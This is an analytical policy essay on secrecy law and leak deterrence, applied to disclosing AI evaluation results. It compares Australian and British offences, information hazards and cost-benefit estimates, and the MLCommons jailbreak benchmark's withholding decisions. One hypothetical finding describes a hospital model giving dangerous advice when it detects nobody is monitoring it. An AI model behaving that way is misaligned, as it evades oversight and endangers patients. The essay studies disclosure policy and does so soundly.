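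The intelligence category would stay as it is, and it could cover much AI testing. Participants at Blight's roundtable noted that some intelligence agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which also works on cyber security, now have functions other than intelligence. If ASD produced the example report as part of its cyber security work, the whole report, including the bare conclusion, would be inherently harmful in law, even if nobody had marked it.

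The bill would also replace section 122.4 with a new offence of improperly using or communicating official information to gain a benefit or cause someone a detriment. It would apply to officials and to others who work for or provide services to the government, and would carry a maximum sentence of two years. The offence neither fits the harm-based model nor depends on classification. The government had in mind a former partner at the accountancy firm PwC, who allegedly used confidential government information to help clients avoid tax.

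Both the ALRC and Blight wanted the general offence to require harm to an essential public interest, but the Parliamentary Library notes that the government did not follow them. The wording could cover much more than tax schemes. Suppose an official gives a newspaper the conclusion of the example report so that the developer will have to delay its model. The official intends to cause the developer a detriment, so whether the disclosure is a crime depends only on whether it is "improper". The Law Council of Australia (2026), which represents the legal profession, supported many of the reforms but said it had significant concerns about this offence.

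Julian Leeser, whose Coalition passed the 2018 law and is now in opposition, defended the law in Parliament as "deliberate, measured and careful". The bill was still before Parliament when Blight spoke to LSJ Online in mid-2026. The Commonwealth of Australia Gazette's *Acts of Parliament assented to* (2026) records that a companion Act received assent on 29 June. That Act keeps the old section 122.4 in force until 29 December 2026. Until the main bill becomes law, a Secret marking can make a disclosure criminal in Australia.

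### Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989

Britain considered an offence based on classification markings long before Australia adopted one. Section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911 made it a crime to disclose without authority anything a government employee learned on duty. In 1972 a committee under Lord Franks called for narrower offences. For defence, internal security, foreign relations and the currency, it recommended that the criminal law protect information classified Secret or above. Prosecutors would have had to prove the classification but not the harm. For information likely to help criminals, prosecutors would have had to prove that likelihood.

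The government introduced a bill along those lines in 1979 but withdrew it for lack of support. In 1988 it instead proposed separate tests of likely harm for different subjects, each as "concrete and specific" as possible so that courts could apply it. Parliament largely adopted this plan in the Official Secrets Act 1989.

For most officials and government contractors, the Act makes a disclosure an offence only if it is damaging. This applies to four subjects: security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and the enforcement of the criminal law. The ALRC explains that the prosecution does not have to prove harm when members of the security and intelligence services disclose security or intelligence information, or when a disclosure concerns intercepted communications or material obtained under certain security service warrants.

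The British test therefore depends partly on who makes the disclosure. AISI belongs to an ordinary government department. If one of its testers and an intelligence officer each described the same security assessment of a model to a journalist, only the tester could argue in court that the disclosure did no damage.

### How harm tests differ

Laws described as "harm-based" can lead to opposite verdicts on the same leak. The verdict depends largely on whether the law requires that the harm happened, that it was likely, or that the person wanted it.

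A law can cover disclosures that cause harm, are likely to cause it, or are intended to cause it. If an official posts a working attack online and the software's owner fixes the flaw before anyone uses it, a law that requires actual harm does not apply, however reckless the official was, but a law that requires only likely harm does. If the official instead posts a harmless fragment of code in the mistaken belief that it will disable a hospital, only a law that covers intended harm applies. The ALRC's offence would have covered all three kinds of disclosure, whereas section 122.2 covers actual and likely harm but not harm that was only intended.

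Australia's Attorney-General's Department told the ALRC that "reasonably likely" harm was a useful model because it is an objective test. It argued that actual harm can be hard to prove when the damage is not obvious, and that requiring proof of intention in every case would be too strict. For outsiders, however, both Blight and the government preferred a test of actual harm. This test leaves some reckless people unpunished, but it prevents journalists from being imprisoned for disclosures that caused no harm.

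An offence can depend on the likely harm of a disclosure without depending on the discloser's state of mind. Section 58 of Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act prohibits unauthorised disclosures that are likely to prejudice the country's security or defence. The prosecutor does not have to show that the person intended that harm or was reckless about it. A harm-based offence can be severe on someone who meant well but misjudged the risk.

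Which interest a rule protects can matter even more. In 2023, Australia's Attorney-General's Department wanted a new offence to cover prejudice to "the effective working of government", a phrase from the Goreng Goreng case. The ALRC had already rejected this as a basis for a crime, and the government eventually decided it did not need such a broad offence. Under such a test, a report showing that government testers had missed a dangerous capability could count as harmful simply because it would reduce public trust in them.

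The term "international relations" is almost as elastic. Blight wanted to limit it to matters such as diplomacy, military relations and cooperation between police or intelligence services, but the government insisted on keeping economic relations as well. This would matter if a foreign institute shared a test result with Australia in confidence. A leak that helped no attacker might still annoy the foreign government or one of its companies, and a prosecutor could present that annoyance as the harm.

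The required degree of harm also varies. The existing definition of harm to Australia's interests uses "harm", "prejudice" and "interfere with" in different places. Participants at Blight's roundtable found the thresholds unclear and thought that "interfere with" might set a very low threshold. The bill would instead use "prejudice" for several interests in the rules for officials, and "serious damage" for most of the security interests in the rules for outsiders.

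Participants at another of Blight's roundtables asked when harm should be judged, but did not settle the question. Likely harm is most naturally judged as of the day of disclosure, while actual harm depends on what has happened since, so a jury assessing it cannot avoid hindsight. With AI, the delay before trial can change the jury's answer. By then, several public models might have the capability that was startling when the official revealed it, and jurors may find it hard to imagine why anyone wanted it secret. A well-drafted offence would specify which date jurors should use.

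### The example report under two offences

Suppose an Australian official outside the intelligence agencies gives the example report to a newspaper. Section 122.2 covers disclosures that harm or prejudice the health or safety of the public or a section of it, or are likely to. Disclosing the working attack would probably meet this test if the attack could disable a hospital's network, but disclosing only the conclusion probably would not.

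The scores and the test design would be harder to judge. A prosecutor would need an expert to explain how an attacker could use them, for example by copying the methods that drew the best performance from the model. The defence could call its own expert to say that competent attackers already knew those methods. Today, if an official had marked the report Secret, the prosecutor could avoid this argument by charging the leaker under section 122.1 instead. The bill would remove that option unless the report fell into another inherently harmful category.

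If an AISI employee leaked the same report in Britain, the most suitable offence would be in section 4 of the 1989 Act, which covers disclosures that result in a crime or would be likely to. The government's 1988 plan called this kind of material "information useful to criminals", which describes the working attack well. To prosecute someone for leaking the report's conclusion, the prosecutor would have to argue that news of the model's ability was itself likely to lead to a crime. This argument resembles McCaslin and colleagues' warning about attention hazards. It might succeed if nobody had suspected the capability, but it would be difficult to make if the developer were already advertising how well its model writes code.

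The two laws could treat a different finding differently. Suppose the report showed that a model used in hospitals gave dangerous advice when it detected that nobody was monitoring it. Publishing this would help few criminals, so section 4 would fit poorly. An Australian prosecutor could try to argue that publication endangered patients by leading them to refuse treatment, although the defence would answer that it protected them.

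### Proving damage without doing more

Prosecutors dislike harm tests partly because a public trial can spread the secret further. The ALRC replied that this problem sometimes disappears because the leak has already made the information and its context public, or because the need for secrecy has passed. In other cases, courts can close hearings and restrict publication. Australia has had special procedures for national security information since 2004.

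Those procedures help only if a judge is willing to use them, and the American judge in the Rosen case refused similar ones. Keeping the evidence about harm secret also disadvantages the defendant, because outside experts who might have disputed it never hear it.

The problem is more serious for some findings than for others. The owner of a flaw that a cyberattack would exploit may well have fixed it before the trial, and an expert could then describe the danger openly. A method for making a biological weapon has no equivalent fix. Explaining to a jury why it would work could be as harmful as the leak, so a court would have to hear that evidence in private or decide the case without it.

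Even in a closed court, harm can be hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Federal Police gave the ALRC the example of leaked plans for a government building. To show likely harm, the prosecution might have to reveal which agency used the building, what it did there, who received the plans and why they wanted them. Harm from disclosing an AI test design can be similarly hard to prove, because the danger depends on the reader's skills and on what else they have.

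Federal prosecutors also doubted whether courts would admit a minister's or senior official's view of the harm, since they generally exclude opinions. The ALRC pointed to the exception for experts, which would let officials with relevant training or experience give evidence on matters such as national security or public safety. That resolves the question of admissibility, but the plans remain just as hard to assess, and criminal courts would not punish some leaks that an agency considers harmful. The ALRC accepted this because it saw administrative penalties and discipline as the main way to control official information.

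Several departments argued that officials, too, would struggle to predict harm. The immigration department said that assessing the effect of a leak about an asylum seeker was subjective, because the effect might involve relatives in another country. The ALRC was not persuaded that this made a harm test unworkable. It reasoned that public servants already had to consider whether a disclosure could damage the working of government, that most disclosures were routine, and that an official in doubt could ask the agency head for permission.

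That reply is weaker when the official has only some of the relevant information. If testers are liable for all the damage that a leaked success rate does in combination with other information, the law punishes them for a risk that nobody had explained to them. Academics at Blight's roundtable raised this as an issue of legal principle. But if testers are liable only for damage they could foresee, an agency may suffer a serious loss and have no one to prosecute.

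In 2020 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a way round both the evidence problem and the partial picture. It argued that the prosecution should no longer have to prove damage, and should instead have to prove what the discloser knew about the damage that might follow. The prosecution could then rely on the defendant's training, warnings from colleagues and the markings on the document, and would have less need to explain in court what damage the disclosure had done to the country. A tester who had no idea that a success rate was dangerous would have a good answer to the charge.

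The drawback of a test of knowledge is that someone could be convicted for a disclosure that did no harm. An AISI employee might publish the example report's scores while wrongly believing that they would help attackers. The prosecution's case could rest mainly on that belief, which would not matter under a test of damage.

The Law Commission paired its proposal with a public interest defence, which that employee could raise. In Australia, Blight advised against a general defence of this kind, and the government agreed, saying it could undermine the protection of sensitive information. The defence would also bring back some of the evidence that the Law Commission's test was meant to keep out of court, because a jury cannot decide whether the benefit of a disclosure outweighed the harm without hearing what the harm was.

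## Judging the harm of releasing an AI evaluation result

A harm-based rule works only if someone can estimate how much harm a disclosure would cause. Prosecutors have to make that estimate after a leak, but evaluators have to make it earlier, when they decide how much of a report to publish, and usually with less information. Most of the thinking on how to do this comes from work on dangerous research in biology, computer security and AI rather than from law.

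### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the standard catalogue of ways in which knowledge can do damage. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types fit AI findings closely:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
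- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes it is enough for a capable group to learn that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard, which McCaslin and colleagues also warned of, can arise even when the information is already public, because a discussion of the most potent options shortens an attacker's search.

The working attack in the example report is a data hazard. The test design is mostly an idea hazard, since a skilled reader could adapt the methods. The bare conclusion, that a model can attack a company network on its own, is an idea hazard if nobody knew this before and an attention hazard otherwise. So repeating a finding that is already public isn't necessarily harmless.

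Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a government institute published cyber results for every major model except one, attackers would know which model to look at.

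Bostrom did not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He thought information hazards were everywhere and that in many cases the best response was to ignore them. A secrecy rule that covered every information hazard would therefore cover almost everything. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a developer may have such an interest when it estimates the harm of publishing a bad result about its own model.

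### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether a given publication helps attackers more than defenders, a question Bostrom had left open. They were responding to a dispute over the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a software flaw after giving the owner time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile.

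How much a release helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Who they are depends on the material. Code helps people with little skill, whereas a strong team could rebuild the code from a paper and gains mainly from the insight. In the example report, the working attack would help weak attackers most, and the methods for getting the best performance out of the model would help stronger ones.

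How much a release helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people would start work on it, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt the remedy. Programmers can often write a fix for a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems, building by building.

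"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It argues that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which, like physical locks, can't be updated remotely the way software can. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people are not going to stop recognising each other by voice.

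That conclusion applies only partly to test results. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that helps people build AI systems, and they counted only effects on security, leaving out benefits such as the public's ability to hold AI laboratories accountable. A model that attacks a network also exploits ordinary software flaws. The network's owners can fix these one at a time, but they can't fix the model's general skill at finding more. Defenders who learn that a model has this skill can respond only with general precautions.

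More recent evidence has weakened the case for withholding code alone. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited descriptions. The agents came close to the original on one tool and matched or exceeded the published performance of a second, but no attempt clearly succeeded on a third. Giving them the full paper instead of the abstract helped modestly on the first tool and made no consistent difference on the others.

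If the same is true of cyberattacks, keeping layer D secret protects little once layer C is public, because a reader with a coding agent could fill in the missing steps. This is far from certain, because the agents in *ReproBAIT* received the training resources they needed and showed signs of partly remembering the tools from their own training. Still, anyone estimating the harm of a technical description now has to assume a more capable reader than Shevlane and Dafoe did.

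### Six factors in the estimate

Six factors cover most of what can make the same kind of finding safe to release in one case and dangerous in another.

| Factor | Release does more harm if | Release does less harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | A reader could reuse the material directly | It gives only a result |
| Availability elsewhere | Only the testers know it | Attackers have it or soon will |
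| Fix | No remedy exists, or it spreads slowly | Owners can fix the weakness quickly |
| Ageing | The material will stay useful for years | New models or updates will overtake it |
| Irreversibility | The damage would be permanent | Victims could recover |
| Combination | It completes a set of facts already public | It adds little to what is known |

Availability elsewhere is the easiest factor to abuse, because a researcher can nearly always say that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should leave that argument out, since everyone would publish if everyone reasoned that way. They suggested that researchers make the decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

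A fair estimate of the harm from releasing a result counts how available the capability itself is. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a comparison between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the recent gap holds, a finding about a closed model's cyber skills will also apply to a freely available model within about half a year. Attackers will then be able to get the capability even if the finding was kept secret, and defenders who were not warned will have lost the time to prepare.

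Cyber findings also go out of date quickly, unlike a method for making a dangerous virus, and the pace is changing. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. These figures are rough because only six of the test tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, but they are a good reason to put a date on any judgement of harm and revisit it within months.

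A tester can release a withheld result later but can't make a published one secret again, which is a reason for caution about publishing. This reason is strongest when better information about the risk is expected. It is weaker when waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if a hospital suffers an attack that a warning would have helped it prevent.

### A worked estimate

The attacker-defender question can be written as a simple formula:

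**Net harm = (rise in chance of misuse × loss from misuse) − (rise in chance that defenders act × loss avoided)**

A positive result favours withholding the material, and a negative one favours publishing it. The table applies the formula to two layers of the example report. The numbers are invented, and "point" means percentage point.

| | Conclusion (layer A) | Working attack (layer D) |
|---|---|---|
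| Rise in chance of misuse | 0.1 point | 5 points |
| Loss from misuse | $1bn | $1bn |
| Expected damage | $1m | $50m |
| Rise in chance that defenders act | 5 points | 6 points |
| Loss avoided | $200m | $200m |
| Expected benefit | $10m | $12m |
| Net harm | −$9m | $38m |

On these numbers, the testers should publish the conclusion and withhold the attack. Compared with publishing the conclusion alone, publishing both makes defenders only one percentage point more likely to act, which is worth $2m, but adds $49m of expected damage.

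If a successful attack would cost $20bn instead of $1bn, the expected damage from publishing the conclusion rises to $20m, twice the expected benefit, and the answer for layer A changes to "withhold". The break-even point is a loss of $10bn. Before an attack, few people could say with confidence whether the loss would be above or below that figure.

The probabilities are no easier to estimate. If misuse would cause a $1bn loss, the conclusion is worth publishing until it raises the chance of misuse by one percentage point. For a $20bn loss, that threshold falls to 0.05 percentage points, a rise nobody could distinguish from zero.

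The $20bn version raises the loss from misuse but keeps the loss avoided at $200m, which assumes that preparation does no more good against a huge attack than against a moderate one. If the loss avoided grew in the same proportion, to $4bn, the benefit of publishing the conclusion would be $200m against $20m of expected damage. Whether the larger loss justifies withholding the conclusion therefore depends on whether defences work against the worst attacks. They probably do to some extent for cyberattacks, since a patched system stays patched however ambitious the attacker is. But they may hardly work at all against an engineered virus with no vaccine, which makes the case for withholding even a general conclusion much stronger there.

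The formula also omits the value of letting the public check a developer's claims and the harm of spoiling a test by revealing it. Legal harm tests are narrower still, because they mainly cover the first half of the formula and leave the benefit to a public interest defence, if there is one.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have publicly disputed this kind of judgement. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wrote papers on how they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

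In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This roughly meant releasing layer A and withholding layer D. The government would look for a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board reversed itself. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

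The board had changed its view of both the risks and the benefits. It no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable misuse, and the revised text made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health agencies spot dangerous strains in the wild. Members were also concerned about international cooperation on influenza, which depends on countries sharing what they find. The compromise the board had recommended in December, giving the details only to selected people, had meanwhile met legal and practical obstacles and was no longer a realistic option.

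Between December and March, the experts changed their estimate of the danger and the benefit, although the viruses were the same. A third of them still disagreed with the majority on Fouchier's paper. The first recommendation at least left the board free to make the second. If the journals had printed everything in December and the board had then grown more worried, it could have done nothing about it.

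### What MLCommons withheld

AI testers now make similar decisions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, designed this one to measure how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The testers gave eight open-weight systems 264 hazardous requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and then disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

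MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. For each category, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage would be, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether they lacked information or physical materials. That last question usefully adds to the six factors, because a publication does little to help an attacker who mainly lacks a rare ingredient.

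| Material | Decision |
|---|---|
| Each system's overall grade, and how far its safety fell under attack | Published |
| Results by hazard, and by type of attack, pooled across all systems | Published |
| Each system's results by hazard, and by type of attack | Withheld in this release |
| The specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code | Withheld, but open to authorised auditors |

The reasons for the last two rows differ. Exact prompts and code would help attackers, and they would also let developers train their models to pass this test without making them safer in general.

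MLCommons withheld the breakdown for each system mainly because the figures weren't reliable enough. A member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition but could not yet meet it. The automated judge made more errors than the target allowed and could answer only "violating" or "non-violating", and the sample was small, at 24 requests per category. A wrong figure could lead attackers to target a system that is no weaker than the others, or reassure the users of one that is weaker. Bostrom's definition leaves out this kind of harm because it covers only true information.

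MLCommons treated two of the gravest hazard categories differently, whereas a rule that withheld results for the most serious hazards as a class would have treated them alike. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything finer than results pooled across systems, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and the main barrier to them is specialised knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse.

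This method depends heavily on which harms count as "realistic". A pessimistic enough tester could imagine a disaster following from any published grade, just as the $20bn loss turned a harmless-looking conclusion into something to hide. MLCommons published the overall grades anyway. It listed its considerations without weighting them, so another group could apply the same list and reach a different decision. But before publication, it showed its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts, which gave people with different concerns a chance to object.

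### What the UK institute publishes

Britain's AISI was more guarded at first. Under its original name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish only a selection of its results. For its first two years it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That report came out in December 2025, and the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (AI Security Institute, 2025) describes it as an attempt to cut through hype and misinformation about what the most advanced systems can do.

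By 2026 AISI was publishing success rates on simulated network attacks. Its April post on Claude Mythos Preview also reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. In the simulated attack, the next best model completed an average of six fewer steps than Mythos Preview. AISI disclosed that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and that performance was still improving at that limit.

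From these facts together, an attacker can learn which model to seek out and that spending more on it will probably raise the success rate. A strict reading of the combination factor might have kept the budget out. But defenders can also see from the budget that the published success rates probably understate the danger, and other testers need it to compare their results. With the working attack left out, the extra risk seems small.

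Published figures also let outsiders dispute a developer's account of its own model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100m to secure critical software, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed all the public evidence it could find to see who was right. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch had led to no cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence for a lower estimate of the chance of misuse, since safeguards or slow attackers could also explain why no catastrophe had occurred. If the testers had kept their scores secret, outsiders would have had much less evidence for making or challenging the comparison.

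## Which rule deters leaks better

Lawmakers create secrecy offences mainly to deter leaks. A rule based on classification seems to do this better than one based on harm, because prosecutors can more easily prove that a document was marked Secret than that its release did damage. A simple model supports this only if officials classify sparingly, and American leak cases provide little evidence for it.

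### The leaker's decision

The standard economic model of deterrence treats a leaker as someone who weighs gains against losses. The person leaks if:

**benefit to the leaker > chance of punishment × severity of punishment**

The leaker's benefit may be money, revenge or the satisfaction of having warned the public. In the invented case below, punishment has a severity of 100, on the same scale as the benefit. The harm-based rule makes punishment for a harmful leak less likely because prosecutors lose some cases when they have to prove damage.

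| | Category-based rule | Harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful leak: chance of punishment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Harmful leak: expected cost | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless leak: chance of punishment | 0.10 | 0 |
| Harmless leak: expected cost | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a tester would get a benefit of 8 from leaking either the working attack or the bare conclusion of the example report. The category-based rule stops both leaks, and the harm-based rule stops neither. On the earlier invented figures, a leaked attack does $38m of net harm and a published conclusion does $9m of good. For testers like this one, the category-based rule does more good than harm unless it suppresses more than about four such conclusions for every attack it stops.

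The result changes for a tester who is determined to leak something. Suppose leaking the conclusion alone is worth 12 to this person, and adding the attack as proof raises that to 15. Under the category-based rule, the penalty is 10 either way, so the tester has no reason to withhold the attack. Under the harm-based rule, there is no penalty for leaking the conclusion, but the penalty for leaking the attack is 6. That is more than the extra 3 the attack brings, so the tester leaks only the conclusion. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for giving someone who will break a rule anyway a reason to do less damage.

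A legislature could also keep the harm test and raise the penalty. With a severity of 134, the expected penalty for a harmful leak under the harm-based rule would be just over 8, enough to stop the first tester from leaking the attack without punishing disclosure of the conclusion. But longer sentences deter only people who consider them beforehand, and a leaker who expects never to be caught may not.

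### Knowing the law in advance

The model assumes that leakers know what the law forbids. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal drafting, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. People are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do.

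In these terms, a classification marking works like a rule and a harm test is a standard. An official might need a lawyer and a cyber expert to judge whether leaking a set of success rates would probably cause damage, and could hardly consult either without revealing the plan to leak. Some people will guess that a dangerous disclosure is safe, and the threat of punishment will not deter them.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A crude rule prohibits some harmless conduct and permits some harmful conduct, but lawmakers can write a more detailed one. For example, a rule could cover only working attacks on unfixed software, a narrow category that testers could recognise in advance. Such a rule could offer the certainty that makes classification attractive as a deterrent without marking the whole report. But someone would have to write it and keep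 it current, which is a burden when models change every few months.

### What overclassification does to the model

The 0.10 chance of punishment depends on how many leaks investigators have to handle. Suppose they can bring 10 successful cases a year and there are 100 criminal leaks. If officials then classify more findings and the number of criminal leaks rises to 250, the same 10 cases give a chance of only 0.04. The expected punishment falls to 4, and the tester with a benefit of 8 leaks the working attack. The harm-based rule, with an expected punishment of 6, is then the better deterrent. The two rules deter equally at about 167 criminal leaks.

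Prosecutors could avoid this by pursuing the harmful leaks first. That would keep the chance of punishment high for those leaks, but it amounts to an informal harm test that nobody outside the department can check. Prosecutors may also choose cases for other reasons. Most leaks that the first Trump administration prosecuted concerned the investigation into Russia, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021). A harm test doesn't fully protect investigators' time either, because they may work on a case for months before they know what damage the leak did.

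Overclassification also affects people who obey for reasons other than fear. In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", because cynical or careless people disregard the system and others manipulate it to protect or promote themselves. He thought a government could best keep its secrets by disclosing as much as possible, so that people would believe the remaining markings.

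Stewart's point can go into the model as a further deterrent, the leaker's own reluctance to reveal something that seems to deserve secrecy. If the expected punishment is 4 and the reluctance is 5, the total is 9, so the tester who would gain 8 by leaking stays silent. If years of needless markings reduce the reluctance to 2, the total falls to 6 and the tester leaks, even though the law and its enforcement have not changed.

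Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, showed this kind of reluctance. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of how the American government treats leaks, recounts that he held back four volumes on diplomacy because he feared that revealing them would do significant harm. He defied the classification markings on thousands of pages but still applied his own harm test. One case can't show how many leakers do the same.

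### Why officials tolerate most leaks

In practice, the chance of punishment has been far lower than any figure in the invented case. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, though he thought a broader definition might double the number. Fewer than 0.3% of leaks led to an indictment, even counting only those that intelligence agencies had reported to the Justice Department or officials had documented publicly. Agencies rarely imposed their own penalties either. Government auditors reviewed 68 leak investigations at the Defense Department from 1975 to 1982 and found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust.

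The usual explanation for why the government punishes so few leakers is that they are hard to catch and harder to convict. Pozen accepted part of this but argued that senior officials also benefit from leaks. They anonymously "plant" stories with reporters, and many disclosures fall somewhere between a plant and a true leak. If the government punished every real leaker, readers could assume that any story for which nobody was fired came from senior officials. Tolerating leaks also placates journalists and members of Congress who want more openness, and it eases some of the problems caused by overclassification.

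Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that the number of cases was low more because the executive was constrained than because it chose restraint. In his view, it faced often underestimated legal and technological obstacles, and political pressure from a public with strong feelings about secrecy.

If Sagar is right, removing the need to prove damage should lead to more convictions and so deter more leaks. If Pozen is right, officials would still ignore most leaks, and a new offence would mainly give them more people they could prosecute. A minister who boasted to a reporter about a secret test of a powerful model would probably still escape prosecution, while a junior tester who revealed that the model had failed might not.

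### Prosecutions, referrals and sentences

A leak referral, or "crimes report", is an agency's formal notice to the Justice Department that someone may have illegally disclosed classified information. The table compares the available referral counts with prosecutions for leaks to the press in selected periods.

| Period | Referrals | People charged |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–2008 | No full count | About 3 |
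| 2009–2016 (Obama) | 316 | 8 |
| 2017–2020 (Trump's first term) | 334 | 8 |
| January 2025 to mid-November 2026 | Not known | 4 |

The Obama-era total combines yearly figures from the Federation of American Scientists and The Intercept. *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (Gosztola, 2026) names the four people in the last row. Three were contractors or former government employees. The fourth was James Comey, a former FBI director, whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 over a disclosure ten years earlier. Gosztola is a journalist who opposes these prosecutions and wants Congress to repeal the Espionage Act.

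Prosecutors brought about one case a year under Obama and two a year in Trump's first term. Referrals also roughly doubled, so in both periods there was about one prosecution for every 40 referrals. If the penalty has a severity of 100, the expected penalty is 2.5, and the true figure must be lower because agencies don't detect or report every leak. The number of cases rose from three to eight without Congress rewriting section 793. Willingness to prosecute and better ways of tracing leakers seem to have mattered more than the legal test.

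Leak referrals fell from 120 in 2017 to 55 in 2020 (the 2020 figure comes from a U.S. Department of Justice letter). Deterrence could explain the drop, but agencies may also have reported fewer of the leaks they found. Many referrals from Trump's first term concerned leaks that had happened under Obama, according to documents that Gosztola cites. The count had also fluctuated earlier, falling from 41 in 2014 to 18 in 2015 and rising to 38 in 2016.

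Sentences for leaking have become heavier. Common Dreams (2014) published a count showing that leakers in Obama-era cases were sentenced to a total of 526 months in prison. Chelsea Manning's 35-year sentence, which Obama later cut short, accounts for 420 of those months, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical leaker faced. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, with six counts that each carry up to ten years (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*). According to the indictment, he had told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone started asking questions. If the indictment is right, he was thinking about detection, as the model predicts, but this did not stop him from leaking.

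### Better tracing

The chance of punishment is the chance that investigators identify the leaker multiplied by the chance that the leaker is then convicted. The invented figures of 0.10 and 0.06 assume a 12% chance of identification, with convictions in five-sixths of category-based cases and half of harm-based ones. If the chance of identification rose to just over 16%, the harm-based rule would also deter the tester with a benefit of 8 from leaking the attack.

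Recent cases suggest that leakers are getting easier to identify. A former senior FBI official told The Intercept that so many people usually have access to a secret that investigators can't narrow the list. But in the case of Ian Brinksman, a contractor whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, investigators compared database logs with phone, email and building records. They alleged that he was the only person they had found who had opened all five classified reports and viewed the five matching articles, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026).

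An AI evaluation may have only a handful of readers, which would make the search for a leaker even easier. By logging every access to the example report, a government institute could probably deter more leaks under either rule, and it would have less need to broaden the offence.

### How weak the evidence is

Nobody knows how many leaks there are, so nobody can calculate the share that leads to punishment or tell whether a new law has reduced the total. A Defense Department committee conceded in 1956 that it could not determine the number or seriousness of unauthorised disclosures. Pozen doubted that any later study could do much better.

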